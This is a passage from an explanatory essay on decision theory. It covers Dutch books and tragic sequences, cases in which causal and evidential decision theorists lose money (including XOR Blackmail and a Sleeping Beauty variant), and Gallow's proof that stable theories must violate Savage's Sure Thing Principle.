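These numbers violate two axioms, since a certainty has a probability of 0.9, and the probabilities of worlds 1 and 2 add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8. But every proposition that is true in world 1 has a positive probability, and its negation has probability zero. You will therefore refuse any bet that would lose you money in world 1, because you see no chance of a gain to make up for the loss. A Dutch book must lose you money in every world, so nobody can make one against you.

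You would bet exactly like someone who was certain that world 1 was actual. A defender of the usual argument could say that you are certain of it, because a person's probabilities are just the prices at which he will bet. Hedden rejects this because it singles out betting from everything else that beliefs lead us to do. If he is right, keeping one's money does not prove coherence, and someone who follows EDT could refuse the Adversarial Offer and the swaps in Utility Cycle and still be incoherent in some other way.

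### Losses from a series of rational choices

Dutch books across time are more controversial than those at one time. When an agent can consider all the bets together, any conflict is within a single state of mind. If he accepts them on different days, the conflict may be between his earlier and later views, and people can change their minds without being inconsistent.

The method may also support false principles. Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book across time to argue for Reflection, the principle that you should now defer to the beliefs you expect to have later. Hedden notes that many philosophers think this principle has counterexamples. For instance, someone who expects to be drunk tonight shouldn't now adopt the confidence in his driving that he expects to have then. Another Dutch book argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, but *Dutch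 Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) argues that it can be resisted. Still, the argument for conditionalization may be stronger than the one-time version in one respect, because the worry about accepting bets separately but not together doesn't seem to arise for it, as Schwarz says, citing Skyrms.

Hedden calls a series of acts a "tragic sequence" if the person who carries it out prefers a different series throughout. Hedden borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with left-wing views will inherit $100,000 at 60, and he knows he will be right-wing by then. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. At both ages he would rather give nothing than make two donations that cancel out, but at each age he prefers to make the donation that suits his views at the time.

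Your preferences can lead to tragedy even if they never change. Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time. You will go to Hell if you eat infinitely many, but otherwise you want to eat as much as you can. No single slice makes the difference between eating finitely many and infinitely many, so you have a reason to eat each one. If you do, you go to Hell.

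Philosophers often infer from such cases that the preferences are irrational. Hedden thinks their best argument is that the agent must either refuse a step he ought to take or carry out a sequence he ought not to. Hedden replies that "ought" applies only to the decisions an agent can make at a given moment. If a hiker could ford a swollen creek but doubts that he could, it isn't irrational for him to look for another crossing. What an agent ought to do has to depend on his present beliefs and desires, and he can be sure of controlling only his present decisions.

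You can still decide now on a whole sequence of choices, and whether you should depends on whether you think the decision will last. If the young nobleman believes he will keep to whatever he decides, he ought to decide to give to the left now and nothing to the right later. If he thinks his decision will make no difference at 60, he can reasonably sign the contract and reasonably give to the right at 60, even though he will have wasted $100,000.

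This would excuse Beauty and the causalist who trades with Demski's bookmaker, provided each separate trade was rational. It doesn't excuse the buyer in the original Adversarial Offer, who makes only one decision and loses money on average.

Hedden allows that some tragic preferences are irrational, but he thinks we need some other reason to condemn them. He suggests one for the man with the pies. You should prefer one thing to another only if you have more reason to want it, and you can't have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry and cherry than apple. A causalist in Utility Cycle can resist this argument, because his three preferences belong to three different choices, and in each he has different beliefs about what the predictor expected.

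Hedden also compares a tragic sequence to a Prisoner's Dilemma between your earlier and later selves, as Schwarz does with Newcomb Insurance. In a two-step case, this can't happen if both selves rank the outcomes in the same consistent order, because they would have to prefer both steps to the second alone, the second alone to neither, and neither to both, which is a cycle. So if two trades leave someone worse off by his own standards at every stage, his preferences either form a cycle or have changed in some way. Demski's causalist comes to value the bet differently when a choice he was predicting becomes one he is making. Causalists think this is a good reason for the change, since he now controls which box he takes, but evidentialists reply that he still doesn't control what is in it.

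## How evidential decision theory loses money

Causalists lose money to bookmakers because they value an act differently when predicting it than when choosing it. Evidentialists value it the same way at both times, but learning what a predictor has done can change their valuations, and they will sometimes pay not to find out. David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory (EDT) "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with this complaint but deny that Newcomb's problem, the case Lewis relied on, supports it.

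### Paying to keep Oliver quiet

In Gallow's game with boxes L and M, M always contains $10 more than L, but both boxes contain $100 more if the predictor expected you to take L. With a 90% reliable predictor, the expected value under EDT is $90 for L and $20 for M.

In a case Gallow adapts from Wells, an evidentialist is playing on behalf of a poor orphan called Oliver. Oliver may look inside both boxes and advise her, but he may not say what he sees. He begs her to take M, as he would no matter what he saw, but she takes L.

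The producers of the game then offer to let Oliver tell her what is in the boxes. She refuses. If she knew the contents, her choice would give her no further evidence about them, so she would take M, and she expects that to bring Oliver only $20. The producers now threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless she listens. She expects Oliver to end up with $90 − $60 = $30 if she doesn't listen and $20 if she does, so she lets them take the $60.

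Whatever the predictor expected, Oliver ends up $70 poorer than if she had listened and taken M, and she knows this in advance. *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable* argues that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values, because EDT sometimes forbids an option that you are certain has the highest value.

The $60 is a certain cost that she could have avoided by listening, but Oliver still gains $30 on average, while an orphan whose player is a causalist gains $20. Wells finds the same pattern in a version with the usual Newcomb sums, where you may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look, and at any lower fee she finishes richer on average than a causalist. Wells therefore doesn't use this version to argue that EDT makes people poor. This version also doesn't meet the standard that Oesterheld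 and Conitzer set in the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer leaves with less than he brought and could have kept his money by walking away.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Gallow objects that the evidentialist violates "deontic reflection" by choosing an option that she knows her better-informed later self will wish she hadn't chosen. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) states a similar principle in terms of values. If your later self differs from you only in having updated on new information, the value you give an act now should equal the value you expect her to give it. Arntzenius compares your later self to a friend who shares your beliefs and desires, then learns something he may not pass on, and can only advise you what to do. He thinks you should surely take the friend's advice, and so you should defer to your later self too.

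Let p be the probability that the predictor expected L. Once Oliver's guardian knows the contents, L will be worth 100 to her and M will be worth 110 if the predictor expected L; otherwise, they will be worth 0 and 10. Her expected values for the boxes after learning the contents are therefore 100p for L and 100p + 10 for M. CDT assigns the boxes these same values before she learns the contents. EDT assigns 90 to L and 20 to M, and no value of p gives both.

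The mismatch comes from EDT's use of conditional probabilities. The probability that the predictor expected L is now 0.9 if she takes L and 0.1 if she takes M. After she hears what is in the boxes, both probabilities will be 1 or both will be 0, so their expected later values are the same. CDT uses the unconditional probability p, whose expected later value is p itself. Arntzenius shows that CDT satisfies the principle for any information about the world before the act, as long as the states are specific enough to settle each act's outcome, or at least the chances of its possible outcomes.

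A causalist can satisfy the principle and still regret his choice. When the buyer in the Adversarial Offer is equally inclined to buy either box, the value he gives B1 is the average of the value he would give it after learning that he will buy B1 and the value he would give it after learning that he will buy B2. But whichever box he buys, learning that he will buy it lowers the value he gives it. Arntzenius adds a theory of deliberation to CDT for this reason.

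An evidentialist can reply that the friend gives poor advice, since people who take M on his recommendation average $20 and people who ignore him and take L average $90. He would also recommend M whatever he saw, so his advice is no evidence about the contents. A causalist will answer that the people who took L were offered more. This repeats the dispute about Newcomb's problem, and a committed one-boxer has little reason to accept a reflection principle that conflicts with one-boxing. Paying to avoid the truth is harder to defend, because it conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that gathering free evidence before a decision is always rational.

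### A coin toss that treats everyone alike

Wells looks for a case where evidentialists end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities. He goes back to his box with the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice, which you must take, either for free or for $3,000. He then adds a predictor, who forecasts whether you will buy the box and sets a light according to these rules:

| | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
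|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected you to buy | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |
| Predictor expected you to take it for free | On | On or off, by a coin toss |

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

If you don't know whether the light is on, EDT tells you to take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average. Suppose the predictor is infallible and you see that the light is on. If you buy the box, the predictor expected you to, so the box must contain the cheque and you gain $3,000. If you take it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and you gain $2,667 on average. If you see that the light is off, buying loses $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000. So whether the light is on or off, an evidentialist who has seen it will pay $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing.

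She can foresee this. She pays the $2,000 fee because paying it and then taking the box for free is worth −$1,000, whereas looking at the light and then buying is worth −$2,000. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

Buying seems attractive once the light is visible because of Simpson's paradox. Buyers do $333 better on average than people who take the box for free, both among those who see the light on and among those who see it off. But buyers see it on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three-quarters of the time. The light being on is a sign of the cheque, so buyers do $3,000 worse overall, even though a fair coin gives everybody the cheque equally often.

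The evidentialist's $1,000 loss is only an expected loss, since she gains $4,000 after the fee whenever the box contains the cheque. She can't refuse the box, but she could have refused to pay the fee. She would then have been $2,000 better off whatever the box contained, and would have made a profit on average. She is much like the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday because he expects to buy badly on Tuesday. Unlike him, she would have learned something new before choosing, about the light, which explains why her later self would choose differently. But she still pays $2,000 to prevent a mistake she could avoid for free.

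With these sums, the predictor must be right about 97% of the time. If the box cost $500 instead of $3,000, the predictor would only need to be right slightly more than 60% of the time, but the evidentialist would then pay less than $500 to avoid seeing the light.

Defenders of EDT may say that the evidentialist loses money only because she can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. If she could, EDT would recommend it. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind himself either, so this can't explain why the causalist does better. Wells accepts the excuse only where no decision theory could avoid the bad result without binding. If Wells is right, the same point counts against Gallow's defence of causalists in Utility Cycle, which also appeals to their inability to bind themselves. Followers of EDT can't bind themselves there either, but they never pay the $60.

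*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. The paper identifies four decision problems that his example could describe and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. This is plausible for people who have already seen the light in the example, since those who buy do better than others who saw the same thing. The argument seems less helpful to an evidentialist who is still deciding whether to pay the fee, because a causalist who knows as much about the box as she does ends up with $2,000 more.

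### Yankees v. Red Sox

Arntzenius had already proposed a betting problem to show that evidentialists can be the poorer group. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game you must place one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents a game on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Before you bet, a perfect predictor of your choices and the games' results tells you whether you will win or lose the bet.

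If an evidentialist hears that she will win her bet, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 to her and a bet on the Red Sox is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet is worth −$2 and the Red Sox bet −$1. She bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of 70 cents per bet. A causalist who keeps thinking that the Yankees are 90% likely to win bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents.

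The loss arises much as it does with the light. After either announcement, people who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than people who bet on the Yankees. But people who bet on the Red Sox are told nine times out of ten that they will lose, while people who bet on the Yankees are told this only one time in ten.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts and that his example is subtly incoherent.

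Wells explains that the average loss of 70 cents counts against EDT's recommendation only if we combine the advice the evidentialist gets after the announcement with the expectations she had before it. Before the announcement, she expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT then recommends the Yankees. After the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but she now expects that bet to do better, and it does for everyone who has heard the same announcement. EDT therefore never recommends a bet that, at the time, she expects to do worse.

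To support the charge of incoherence, Ahmed and Price draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in causing the past. To see the kind of trouble that may arise, suppose a gambler bets on the Yankees whenever he hears that he will lose and on the Red Sox whenever he hears that he will win. If the announcements are always true, the Yankees lose every game he bets on. But the Yankees win 90% of their games, so the predictor usually can't tell him anything true. The story is consistent only if gamblers don't react to the announcements in this way, or if their bets somehow affect the games.

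The causalist's 70-cent gain is also doubtful. Arntzenius assumes in a note that the causalist has no beliefs about which bet he will place, but Wells drops this assumption. If the causalist hears that he will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, he must conclude that the Yankees will lose, so the Red Sox look better. If he then expects to bet on the Red Sox, he must conclude that the Yankees will win. He is in the position of the man in Damascus, and he can't foresee that he will always bet on the Yankees. Wells adds that if both players could pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, both would pay it and finish equally rich, so causalists too will sometimes pay to avoid information.

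The evidentialist's loss here is expected, not certain, and she can't decline to bet. If she could, she would decline whenever she heard that she would lose, and win $2 whenever she did bet. The case therefore doesn't meet the standard that critics used against CDT. Schwarz makes a more modest point with it. He cites it as an example of evidentialists doing statistically worse than people who follow another rule, to question whether one-boxers' wealth shows that they are rational. Ahmed and Price would say that even this comparison isn't fair.

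### A letter about termites

In 2020, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discussed a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both, which is what "XOR" means. His letter explains this rule.

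| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is disposed to pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She is disposed to refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Suppose that the predictor is infallible and the letter has arrived. If she pays, the house has no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, the house has termites, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying can't change whether the house already has termites and leaves her $1,000 poorer either way.

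People who pay have termites just as often as people who refuse, and the predictor doesn't threaten to release any. If 1% of houses have termites, someone who would pay receives a letter 99% of the time and hands over $990 on average. Someone who would refuse receives a letter only 1% of the time and never hands over anything. When she does receive one, it means her house has termites, but they would have been there without the letter.

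If the predictor's forecasts are only 90% accurate, a homeowner who has the letter can calculate that her house has about a 0.1% chance of termites if she pays and about an 8% chance if she refuses. With $1,000,000 at stake, EDT still recommends paying.

Before any letter arrives, a homeowner who would pay has an expected loss $990 greater than one who would refuse. Once a letter arrives, paying is certain to leave her $1,000 poorer than refusing would. Refusing wouldn't cause any damage, but an evidentialist will say it still has a cost because it would be strong evidence of termites. That resembles the argument for one-boxing, but one-boxers are richer on average than two-boxers. People who pay the predictor are richer on average than people who refuse only among those who received a letter.

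The main weakness of XOR Blackmail is that the predictor knows about the termites and the homeowner doesn't. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) requires that the whole process of making offers use no information that the agent lacks. The Adversarial Offer meets this requirement, because the seller offers the boxes regardless of her forecast. XOR Blackmail doesn't, and hiring an uninformed messenger wouldn't help, because whether the homeowner receives a letter would still depend on the termites. The violation is less serious than usual, though. Offers that depend on hidden information are unfair mainly because they can trick people who don't know why they received them, and the homeowner knows the rule for sending the letter and draws the right conclusion from it.

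### A Dutch book for evidentialists

Conitzer gives a Dutch book that does meet this requirement. It is a variation on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, a halfer who follows CDT can lose money for certain. A halfer who follows EDT avoids that loss because she treats accepting a bet as evidence that she also accepts it on any other day she wakes, so she counts its costs on both days. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) likewise defends halfers by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

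In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she can't remember Monday. Each time, she sees only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The table gives her gains and losses if she accepts every bet:

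| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet on Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Bet on Tuesday | Not offered | 9 | 9 | Not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

She accepts the first bet because it returns 21 on average and costs 20. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out black followed by grey, and she gives each of the other three sequences a probability of 1/3. In two of them, she also wakes in a black room. The two rooms differ only in colour, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she accepts in the black one, which would give her a total gain of 18 across the two rooms. In the third sequence, she loses 24. EDT therefore values accepting at 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24, or 4, and she accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she is certain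 to lose 2 overall.

Knowing all this in advance doesn't help her. She will be offered the later bets whether or not she takes the first one, and if she accepts only the later bets, she loses 3 on average. Taking the first bet turns that into a certain loss of 2, so it is still worth taking. A causalist in a white room values the later bet at 2/3 · 33 − 24, or −2, and refuses it. He takes only the first bet, which gains him 1 on average.

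Accepting in both white and black rooms is a bad policy, but it looks good whenever Beauty has to decide. The four sequences contain eight awakenings. In the six that take place in white or black rooms, she values the policy at 4. In the two that take place in grey rooms, where nobody offers her a bet, she would value it at −24, because she would know she had already lost Monday's bet. The average over all eight is −3, which is exactly what the policy is worth before the experiment.

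The argument assumes that Beauty should give the three remaining sequences equal probability when she wakes. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because she wakes in a white room exactly once in each. She could avoid the loss by ignoring grey awakenings when she assigns probabilities, because white followed by grey would then have a probability of 1/2 and accepting would be worth −3. Conitzer thinks it would be hard to justify ignoring those awakenings without referring to which bets are on offer, and Beauty's beliefs shouldn't depend on that.

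The more controversial assumption is that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black room by s, EDT values accepting at 6s − 2, which is positive when s is above 1/3. Conitzer allows that a brain examination might show that different parts of her brain make decisions in white and black rooms, and she could then reasonably treat the two choices as unrelated. But the examination might equally show that colour has no influence on her decisions, and EDT would then lose her money. He compares the default case to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly. We would expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we knew of a reason the side mattered.

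Beauty is certain to lose money, though she knows the rules from the start and could avoid the loss by refusing every bet. The bookmaker needs no more information than she has, and could sleep and lose his memory when she does. The case therefore meets the standard for a Dutch book that critics used against CDT. But it doesn't give causalists a counterpart to the single purchase in the Adversarial Offer, because the loss takes more than one decision. An evidentialist could adopt Hedden's view that a series of rational choices may end in a foreseeable loss.

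Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They can't communicate. If both follow EDT, they are certain to lose 2 between them. Schwarz defended the causalist who lost $5 alongside his clone by pointing out that, given what the clone did, he couldn't have done better. The two women have no such defense, because whatever one of them does, the other's bet loses 2 on average, so each would have done better to refuse.

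Briggs has another Dutch book against evidentialists who are thirders. Causalists are open to Dutch books too, whether they are halfers or thirders. So both halfers and thirders can lose money for certain in some version of Sleeping Beauty, whichever of the two theories they follow.

Conitzer doesn't think his argument applies when a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's decision, rather than about similar choices. He suggests that evidentialists might retreat to a version of EDT restricted to such cases, though he isn't sure they could state it coherently. The restriction could be awkward in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a simulation of your choice to decide how to fill the boxes, your choice is evidence about their contents only because it is evidence about a similar choice in the simulation. An evidentialist who ignored that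 evidence would have no reason to take one box.

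## Why a stable theory must break the Sure Thing Principle

Followers of CDT and followers of EDT can both be certain to lose money, so several philosophers have looked for a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, and is stable, as EDT is. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* proves that no plausible stable theory can satisfy Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which orthodox CDT satisfies. Gallow has proposed a stable theory himself, so he is acknowledging a drawback of his own view.

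### Ranking options from two tables

Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options from two tables alone. One table gives the value of each option in each state, and the other gives the probability of each state given each option. Neither table changes as you lean towards an option, so the ranking can't change either. EDT needs only these tables, but orthodox CDT also needs your probability of choosing each option.

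A decision can be unstable even without a predictor. Suppose you have travelled back in time to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, but you don't know which, and you can stop only one of them. You know from history books that the library burned, and nobody can change the past. So whichever general you stop, the other one had the orders, and stopping him instead would have saved the library.

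Gallow's self-reinforcing example assumes that only the well-being of actual people matters morally. You must choose which of two embryos will develop into a person, and you know that this person's life will be worth living. If you choose the left embryo, the interests of the person it becomes count, but the person who would have come from the right embryo never exists, so theirs don't. Choosing the right embryo would therefore have been worse. By the same reasoning, if you choose the right embryo, choosing the left one would have been worse.

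Under orthodox CDT, you should stop the general on the left if you expect to stop the one on the right. But once you are stopping the one on the left, you should stop the one on the right. Gallow objects that a permission you lose by using it was never a genuine permission. In the embryo case, he objects to a prohibition that lapses as soon as you break it. Causalists who agree with Armendt that advice changes just because it responds to evidence will not be troubled by this, but the proofs don't depend on the objection.

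Gallow's example of a stable theory permits an option if some equilibrium gives it a positive probability. In an equilibrium, every option you might choose has an expected value at least as high as every alternative. The library case has one equilibrium, in which you are equally likely to stop either general. The embryo case has three equilibria, one where you are equally likely to choose either embryo and two where you are certain to choose a particular one. You can find these equilibria from the two tables without knowing what anyone expects to do. The theory therefore permits either option in both cases.

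### The businessman and the election

Savage introduced his principle in 1954 with a story, which *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage said he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

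The story works because buying a property won't change who becomes president. Richard Jeffrey changed it to an election for mayor, in which the purchase would improve the chances of a Democrat who would be a disaster for the city. Buying might then be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but a terrible idea before it. Jeffrey argued in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that principles of this kind are acceptable only with suitable qualifications.

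According to Pearl, Jeffrey wanted to restrict the Sure Thing Principle to cases where the states are independent of the choices. Pearl thinks this excludes too much, because a choice can be evidence about something it doesn't affect. He credits Gibbard and Harper with seeing that we need only exclude cases where the choice causally affects the state.

The Sure Thing Principle needs some restriction, as a game devised by Colin Blyth shows. Suppose that in some set of records, smokers succeed more often than non-smokers among the men and also among the women, but non-smokers succeed more often overall. You choose whether to draw records at random until you get a smoker or until you get a non-smoker, and you win $1 if that person succeeded. You would prefer a smoker if you knew you would draw a man, and also if you knew you would draw a woman. But you should choose a non-smoker, because your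 choice changes the chance of drawing a man.

Gallow states the principle with the causal proviso. A ≈ B means that A and B are equally rational, A ⪰ B means that A is at least as rational as B, and a vertical bar means "supposing that".

If the choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and A ≈ B | not-E, then A ⪰ B if and only if A ⪰ B | E.

Gallow's example is a bet that the world will end tonight. If it ends, nobody will collect, so taking the bet and refusing it are equally rational on that supposition. You can therefore ignore that possibility and just ask whether you should bet supposing the world survives. He also states the Weak Sure Thing Principle, which applies only if A and B have the same outcome whenever E is false.

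Orthodox CDT satisfies both versions because it gives each state the same probability whichever option it is evaluating. If two options are equally good when E is false, that part of the calculation cancels out.

EDT breaks even the weak version. Suppose we change Gallow's game with boxes L and M so that both are empty if the predictor expected M. If she expected L, L still contains $100 and M $110. The boxes differ only if she expected L, and then M is better, so the principle favours M. With a 90% reliable predictor, EDT values L at $90 and M at $11, so it favours L. But EDT satisfies the principle under Jeffrey's stricter proviso, which here requires each prediction to be as probable given L as given M.

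### Hopeless options and averages

The proofs need two further assumptions. One is that an option is irrational if it is certain to turn out worse than every alternative, in the strong sense that, for each alternative, there is some sum the option never reaches and the alternative always exceeds. This doesn't rule out one-boxing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but one-boxing may pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing may pay only $1,000, so no such sum exists. Evidentialists can therefore accept the assumption.

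Wedgwood's formula can rank a dominated option first. Suppose you can take one of two boxes or throw away $1. An almost infallible predictor puts $100 in whichever box she expects you to leave behind, but leaves both empty if she expects you to throw away the dollar. In each state, the formula subtracts the average payoff of all the options from each option's payoff. Each box then scores about −33, while throwing away the dollar scores about −0.67, so it comes out best. Wedgwood avoids this result only because he removes dominated options before applying the formula.

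The other assumption is that a stable theory treats an expected sum like a known sum for someone who is neutral about risk. Gallow illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may take or refuse $1,000. A predictor who is 80% reliable has put $1,000,000 in your bank account if she expected you to refuse. If you take the $1,000, you can expect $201,000 in total, and refusing would have been worth $200,000. If you refuse, you can expect $800,000, and taking the money would have been worth $801,000.

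In the second game, an infallible predictor fills two boxes, labelled "take" and "refuse", with exactly these sums. If she expected you to choose the "take" box, it contains $201,000 and the "refuse" box contains $200,000. If she expected you to choose the "refuse" box, they contain $801,000 and $800,000 respectively. Gallow assumes that a stable theory must rank the options the same way in both games. For someone who is neutral about risk, the ranking therefore depends only on these four averages, the expected values of each option conditional on each choice.

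Gallow's assumption doesn't apply to risk-averse people. His argument only requires that a stable theory give advice to risk-neutral people.

### Two games with the same table

The first proof uses a predictor who is practically never wrong. She put $1 in whichever of boxes A and B she expected you to leave behind. But there was a 10% chance, whatever she expected, that her assistant ignored her instructions and put the $1 in A. Call this game Assistant. (Gallow gives the proof without a story and writes δ for the 10%.)

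If you take A, it contains the $1 only if the assistant interfered, so A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9. If you take B, the $1 is in A whether or not the assistant interfered, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0:

| | Given that you take A | Given that you take B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of B | 0.9 | 0 |

If the assistant interfered, A contains $1 and B is empty, so A is more rational. If he didn't, the predictor has put $1 in the box she expected you to leave. The boxes then differ only in their labels, so a stable theory must rank them equally. Your choice doesn't affect whether he interfered, so any stable theory that satisfies the Sure Thing Principle must favour A when applied to this table.

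But the principle also allows us to rescale a column of the table without changing the ranking. Subtract 0.1 from both numbers in the left-hand column, which leaves 0 and 0.8, and multiply them by 1.25:

| | Given that you take A | Given that you take B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0 | 1 |
| Value of B | 1 | 0 |

This table is symmetric, so the theory must rank A and B equally. It can't do that if it must also favour A.

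Another game, Half-Dollars, shows why rescaling is allowed. It has no assistant. If the predictor expected you to take B, she put $1 in A. If she expected you to take A, there was an 80% chance that she put $1 in B and a 20% chance that she put 50 cents in each box. If you take A, A is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and B is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If you take B, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. These are the same four numbers as in Assistant.

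If both boxes contain 50 cents, it doesn't matter which you take. Your choice can't affect whether they do, so by the Weak Sure Thing Principle you may ignore that possibility. That leaves the symmetric game, in which a stable theory must rank the boxes equally. To satisfy the principle, a stable theory must therefore favour A in Assistant and neither box in Half-Dollars. But it can't distinguish between the two problems for someone who is neutral about risk.

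Gallow proves the general result by extending an argument from an unpublished manuscript by Weatherson. He adds a state in which every option has the same value β. The new state has probability 1 − α if you choose one particular option and 0 if you choose any other. Each number x in that option's column then becomes αx + (1 − α)β, and the ranking must stay the same. In Half-Dollars, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. By repeating such steps, you can multiply a column by any positive number and add any constant to it.

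Orthodox CDT can satisfy the principle in both games because its verdicts depend on your act probabilities. If a is your probability of taking A, A is worth 1 − 0.9a and B is worth 0.9a, so the boxes tie when a is 5/9. In Half-Dollars, only people who take A find 50 cents in each box, so supposing that the boxes don't contain 50 cents each lowers a from 5/9 to 1/2. The boxes also tie on that supposition. In Assistant, supposing that the assistant didn't interfere leaves a at 5/9, because it is no evidence about your choice. B looks better on that supposition, so the principle doesn't apply, because it requires a tie.

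A defender of stability could deny that symmetric options must be equally rational and say that they are incomparable. Gallow's definition excludes this, since a stable theory must always rank one of two options as at least as rational as the other. He suggests that people who believe in incomparability can read "at least as rational as" as "not less rational than". But he also requires the relation to be transitive, and "not less rational than" may not be. For example, two incomparable careers may remain incomparable after the salary in one rises slightly, even though the raise makes that career better than it was. Incomparability therefore seems to offer a way to avoid the proof's conclusion, but a theory that relied on it would often not rank the options.

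### Three boxes

The other proof uses only the Weak Sure Thing Principle but needs a stronger assumption about hopeless options. Gallow assumes that you may choose among the other options as though a hopeless one had never been on the menu.

Suppose one of three boxes, A, B and C, contains $60. Whichever box you take, there is a 1/3 chance that the money is in it, a 1/2 chance that it is in the next box, and a 1/6 chance that it is in the one after that, with A following C. The three boxes are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally.

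If the money is in C, A and B both pay nothing. By the weak principle, A and B must therefore also rank equally supposing the money isn't in C. On that supposition, the boxes have these expected values:

| | Given that you take A | Given that you take B | Given that you take C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $24 | $20 | $45 |
| Value of B | $36 | $40 | $15 |
| Value of C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A stable theory must treat these averages like known sums. C is then hopeless, because it always pays nothing while the other boxes always pay at least $15. If we remove C, only the first two columns matter. A never pays more than $24 and B never pays less than $36, so A is hopeless too. B must therefore be more rational than A, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that they rank equally.

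This proof is harder for someone who believes in incomparable options to reject. It seems to require only that neither A nor B is better than the other when all three boxes are on offer, and the symmetry guarantees that.

Orthodox CDT satisfies the Sure Thing Principle, but it can break the rule about removing hopeless options. Gallow's example is Three Doors. Door P always pays $100, and door X always costs you $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor expected you to choose X, and otherwise nothing. If your probability of choosing X is x, CDT values Q at 101x dollars and P at 100, so under CDT you should choose Q when x is above about 99%. If X were removed, you would know that Q pays nothing, and under CDT you should choose P.

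Adding a door that nobody should open has therefore changed CDT's choice between the other two. People who want stability will reject this change, because you know that P pays $100 and Q pays nothing as long as you don't choose X. A causalist can reply that a rational person would never be 99% confident that he would throw away $100. But someone who applies CDT to his present beliefs, as Armendt recommends, could briefly have that belief and act on it.

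If he deliberates to equilibrium instead, he will choose P. X always looks worst, so its probability falls, and Q soon looks worse than P. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories avoid the mistake this way, but Gallow notes that they break the Sure Thing Principle as well. They aren't stable either, because their advice can depend on your initial act probabilities.

### How the revised theories rank the boxes

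Gallow counts EDT as stable, together with revised causal theories by Egan, Arntzenius, Wedgwood, Spencer, Barnett, Podgorski and himself. Their verdicts on Assistant and Half-Dollars differ:

| | Stable? | Assistant | Half-Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required of a stable theory by the principle | | A | Either box |
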